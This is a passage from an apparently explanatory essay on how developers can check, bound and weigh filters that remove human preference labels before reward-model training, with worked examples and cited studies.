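Repeated items show how much raters' answers vary, and can also show whether their standards have changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated six new AI-generated research ideas in each round, plus one human-written idea that stayed the same. If the average score for the new ideas rises by 6 points between rounds and the score for the repeated idea rises by 4, then 2 points of the rise reflect better ideas, assuming the drift affects all ideas equally.

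Better working conditions may improve labels more than any filter. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same people labeled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. Giving them notes on each task, such as how controversial it was and what a good answer needed, improved the reward model by 1.1 points. Also letting them use search engines and AI models brought the improvement to 3.2 points. However, raters who consult an AI model may adopt its preferences.

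### Setting the rule

Before seeing any choices, the developer should write down the process evidence the filter uses, its threshold and the reason for both. For inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having raters score some clear-cut items twice and setting the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between the two scores. If attentive raters' two scores differ by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the threshold would be between 13.5 and 16 points.

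Survey research shows how much can depend on these decisions. Schmidt and colleagues applied several filters to the same survey data, then measured the size of well-known psychological effects, such as anchoring, among the people who remained:

| Filter | 10% removed | 33% removed | 66% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Attention checks | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Time per page | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
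| Variation in reading speed | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Neural network using all the measures | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

A researcher who filtered only by attention checks could report an effect of 0.27 or 0.98 by changing the threshold. A larger effect doesn't mean that the filter kept better answers. After the reading-speed filter removed two-thirds of the participants, the rest passed only 54% of the attention checks, compared with 73% after random removal, yet the effect was more than twice as large. Schmidt and colleagues built the neural network to keep researchers from choosing the filter themselves, but they admit that someone still has to choose its threshold.

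Researchers who clean preference data have the same freedom. For some methods, *Clean First, Align Later* tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels and used the best result in its main comparison. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, one method's best average reward was 6.53, just above the 6.51 for unfiltered data, but its average across all four removal rates was only 6.28. A developer can avoid overstating a filter's benefit in this way by choosing the removal rate on one part of the data and testing it on another.

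Sometimes a rule has to change, for instance because a broken page slowed everyone down for a day. The developer can then report results under both the old and new rules.

### Comparing the kept and removed labels

Suppose a time limit removes 30 of 100 labels. A has 42 of the 70 labels it keeps (60%) and 12 of the 30 it removes (40%). If the removed labels were random clicks, they would split about evenly, and 12 out of 30 is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. If 3,000 removed labels split the same way, random clicking could not explain it. The filter would be removing either a bias towards B or sincere votes for B.

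"A" and "B" mean something different on every item, so a developer who pools items has to compare the removed and kept labels by a feature that the items share. For example, raters might have chosen the longer or more cautious answer more often in the removed labels than in the kept ones.

The developer should also compare groups of raters. In this example, the limit removes many more labels from people reading in a second language:

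| Raters | Labels | Kept | Kept labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language readers | 60 | 54 (90%) | 30 (56%) |
| Second-language readers | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12 (75%) |

To restore the balance, the developer can give each kept label the weight

weight = 1 / (chance of being kept)

Each first-language label then counts 1.11 times and each second-language label 2.5 times. A gets 30 × 1.11 + 12 × 2.5, or about 63 votes out of 100. The uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so the 70 labels give an estimate about as precise as 60 equally weighted ones would. If the filter had removed every second-language reader, weighting could not have made up for their missing labels.

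Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people whose labels the filter removed would have answered like those whose labels it kept. Here, the 16 second-language readers whose labels the filter kept represent all 40. The assumption would fail if the slowest readers had the most trouble with B's wording and so would have favored A even more strongly. The developer also has to use the labeler's group, not their choice, to calculate the chance that a label is kept, because calculating it separately for A and B votes would undo the filter and restore the original 54%.

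### Worst-case bounds

The remaining labels can't confirm this assumption, as Molenberghs and colleagues proved. But the developer can work out how wrong the result could be without it. Suppose all 30 people whose labels the filter removed would have chosen B if they had read the answers properly. A's share of the full sample would be 42%. If all 30 would have chosen A, it would be 72%. In general,

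lowest share = (fraction kept) × (A's share of kept labels)

highest share = lowest share + (fraction removed)

Although A won 60% of the kept labels, either answer could have won a majority of the full sample. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, A's lead in reward could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.94.

The range is always as wide as the fraction removed. A 60% majority among the remaining labels is safe only if the filter removed less than a sixth of the labels, while an 80% majority is safe even if it removed just over a third. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because raters disagreed. If a filter removed 15% of the labels on a question, such a 60% majority would make up at least 51% of all the labels.

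These bounds assume that the kept labels reflect people's real opinions and that everyone removed had an opinion worth counting. They also ignore sampling error, which adds about 11 points either way with 70 labels. If the developer can show that 20 of the 30 removed labels came from bots, only 80 people remain, and A's share must be between 53% and 65%. Knowing why the filter removed each label can therefore establish that A has a majority when the votes alone are not enough.

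The extremes are unlikely, since 30 people rarely all agree. A developer could report the reweighted estimate of 63% as the best guess and 42% to 72% as the range the data guarantee.

### Asking the rater again

The developer can narrow the range by returning some of the removed items to the same raters when they are rested and have plenty of time. If 20 of the 30 answer again and 8 of those 20 choose A, then A has between 50 and 60 of the 100 votes.

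These figures assume that the second answer is the right one. The closest test of that assumption, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), used a task with clearer standards than most preference labelling. Four people judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense.

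On a second look, the four annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Some of the rest were simple mistakes. One annotator had apparently read a price of 5 or 6 cents as 5 dollars, and all four later rejected that explanation. Other cases were less clear. Another annotator had said that "5 or 6 cents" contradicted a price of up to $5 and later rejected this label, but two of the other three accepted it.

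The second look also changed the balance of answers. People upheld 94% of their "neither" labels but only 84% of their "follows" and 82% of their "contradicts" labels. They may have claimed too much the first time, or reading conflicting explanations may have made "neither" look safer. A developer who wants the rater's own second opinion should therefore hide other people's answers as well as her earlier choice.

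People also change their answers for no particular reason. A rater who picks A 80% of the time, however rested she is, will give a different answer on 32% of repeated items. So the developer should re-ask some unflagged items too, and ask about each item a third time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which uses the data from *VariErr NLI*, counts a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejects it. It acknowledges that one retrospective check can't reveal how unstable the checking itself is. A third answer can. With 200 flagged and 200 unflagged items, the results might look like this:

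| | Flagged items | Unflagged items |
|---|---|---|
| First and second answers match | 62% | 80% |
| Second and third answers match | 79% | 80% |

Once rested, these raters are as consistent on the flagged items as on the others, so the original conditions probably made their first answers less reliable. If the second and third answers to the flagged items had also matched only 62% of the time, those items would be close calls, and the filter would be removing raters who were torn.

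Re-asking raters can show whether tiredness or haste changed their choices, but not always which choice to train on. If raters mostly switch from the warmer answer to the more accurate one, we need a further argument for preferring their second choice.

One argument for trusting later judgements is that they often draw on more information. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) gives the example of what happened after people acted on the model's advice. That is a good reason to trust a later judgement of whether the advice worked, but it doesn't apply to a rater who has only had more time. Another difficulty is choosing when to stop asking. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) evaluates an outcome by the preferences a person has at the end of a period, and accepts that the verdict depends on when the period ends. Someone who changes her mind on Thursday may change it back next month, so a developer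 who stops asking on Thursday is choosing which of her answers to use.

So unless the rater can point to something she missed the first time, the only reason to prefer her second answer is the conditions in which she gave it. The developer can either justify preferring those conditions in advance or keep both answers at half weight.

### Training with and without the filter

A developer can also judge a filter by the performance of the model trained on the data it keeps. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) compares a customer support system trained on the same batches of feedback with and without an AI filter that removed 14.3% of the examples. When trained on the filtered feedback, the system found 3.8 percentage points more of the relevant material in its searches.

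Preference data needs a third version, in which the developer deletes as many labels at random as the filter removed. This separates the effect of which labels were removed from the effect of having fewer. Each version needs several training runs because results vary by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues used 30 runs per version.

The harder problem is finding a fair test. Suppose 45% of careful raters prefer A and 55% prefer B, and a filter wrongly removes 60% of the votes for B. A then has 67% of the remaining labels. A reward model trained on them predicts A, while one trained on all the labels predicts B. Their accuracy depends on which labels the developer tests them against:

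| Reward model | Tested on filtered labels | Tested on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on filtered labels | 67% | 45% |
| Trained on all labels | 33% | 55% |

When one model is trained on filtered labels and another on unfiltered labels, each scores higher than the other on the test that matches its training data. A benchmark built with the same filter will therefore make the filter look good even when the filter has reversed the raters' preference. An unfiltered benchmark is no more reliable for evaluating a good filter, because it contains the errors that the filter removed.

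A similar problem arises when the same AI model both filters the labels and grades the results. In *Clean First, Align Later*, GPT-4o did both with the same prompt. This doesn't seem to have helped its filter much, as the resulting model won or tied only 49% of the comparisons on Anthropic's data. But counting ties as successes makes every filter look better, because two identical models that tie on 40% of questions would each win or tie 70% of the time.

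A better test uses new labels from different raters, collected under conditions that the developer has justified in advance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that test labels from the same strained workforce would hide the bias. The developer should also break down the results by rater group. Fleisig and colleagues note that most evaluations still compare models with majority labels, which would not reveal that a filter had removed a minority's views.

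Such a test can need many labels. If people prefer the filtered model's answers 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At 52%, the number is about 4,900. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes comparing pairs of models on Arena's site. Every pair in which each model won between 40% and 60% of the early votes was still too close to call after more than 200 votes.

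### Deleting, down-weighting or keeping

Few experiments compare these options on real human labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, did so with MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of answers. They trained the same small language model on several versions of the data and measured how often its answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks:

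| Treatment of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything except ties | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Delete the comparisons raters were least confident about | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Give contested comparisons less weight | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Relabel using estimates of each rater's reliability | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Relabel and give contested comparisons less weight | 46.6% | 38.3% |

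Down-weighting alone made little difference, perhaps because it was so mild. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a comparison that split the raters evenly still had 57% of the weight of a unanimous one. Relabeling worked better, but it also turned many contested comparisons into ties, which the researchers then dropped, leaving about 19% fewer comparisons to train on. Relabeling also builds on Dawid and Skene's method, so it can give a careful minority rater a low reliability score. Many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labeled very few items.

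Reversing suspect labels is riskier than deleting them. *Clean First, Align Later* compared the two methods on labels that most of a committee of reward models rejected, and reversing gave worse results on all four datasets. The researchers examined 50 of the rejected labels in HelpSteer2 and found that many came from poor prompts, such as a bare greeting. Neither answer to such a prompt is clearly better, so reversing the label doesn't correct anything.

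Other experiments add artificial errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reversed 20% to 40% of the labels at random, then learned which ones to down-weight. On a summarisation task, its method beat every alternative tested. But this result is little evidence of how the method would perform with raters whose mistakes are all in the same direction.

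These results give some support to removing comparisons that the raters were unsure about. They don't show that the resulting models are closer to what people want, because AI judges scored both benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used.

### Whether developers can afford it

Some of these checks cost almost nothing, even in a large labelling project. Random order, a written rule, a comparison of kept and removed labels, and worst-case bounds need only records that the platform can store anyway.

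Repeating items costs more. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. At the same rate, re-asking 400 items twice would add $400 and a final test with 780 comparisons another $390, bringing the three checks to about a fifth of the budget. The last two take up a smaller share of the budget as a project grows, because the number of labels they need stays the same. Testing for a 52% preference would use about half of the $5,000 budget, but very little of a $500,000 contract.

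Checking individual raters adds proportionally more work when each one labels few items. The 6,400 people who worked on NVIDIA's dataset gave only about 20 to 30 labels each, so the minimum of 15 repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would have increased the work by at least half. A developer with such a workforce can instead repeat one or two items per rater and measure the consistency of the whole group. That would be enough to check a rule about late or fast labels, but not to decide which people to remove.

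Ghafouri and colleagues reserve their most thorough plan for widely used datasets and high-stakes training. The plan includes re-asking 20% to 30% of items after a week or two and interviewing some of the raters, and it roughly doubles the cost. The researchers say that nobody yet knows how much checking is needed to noticeably improve the data.
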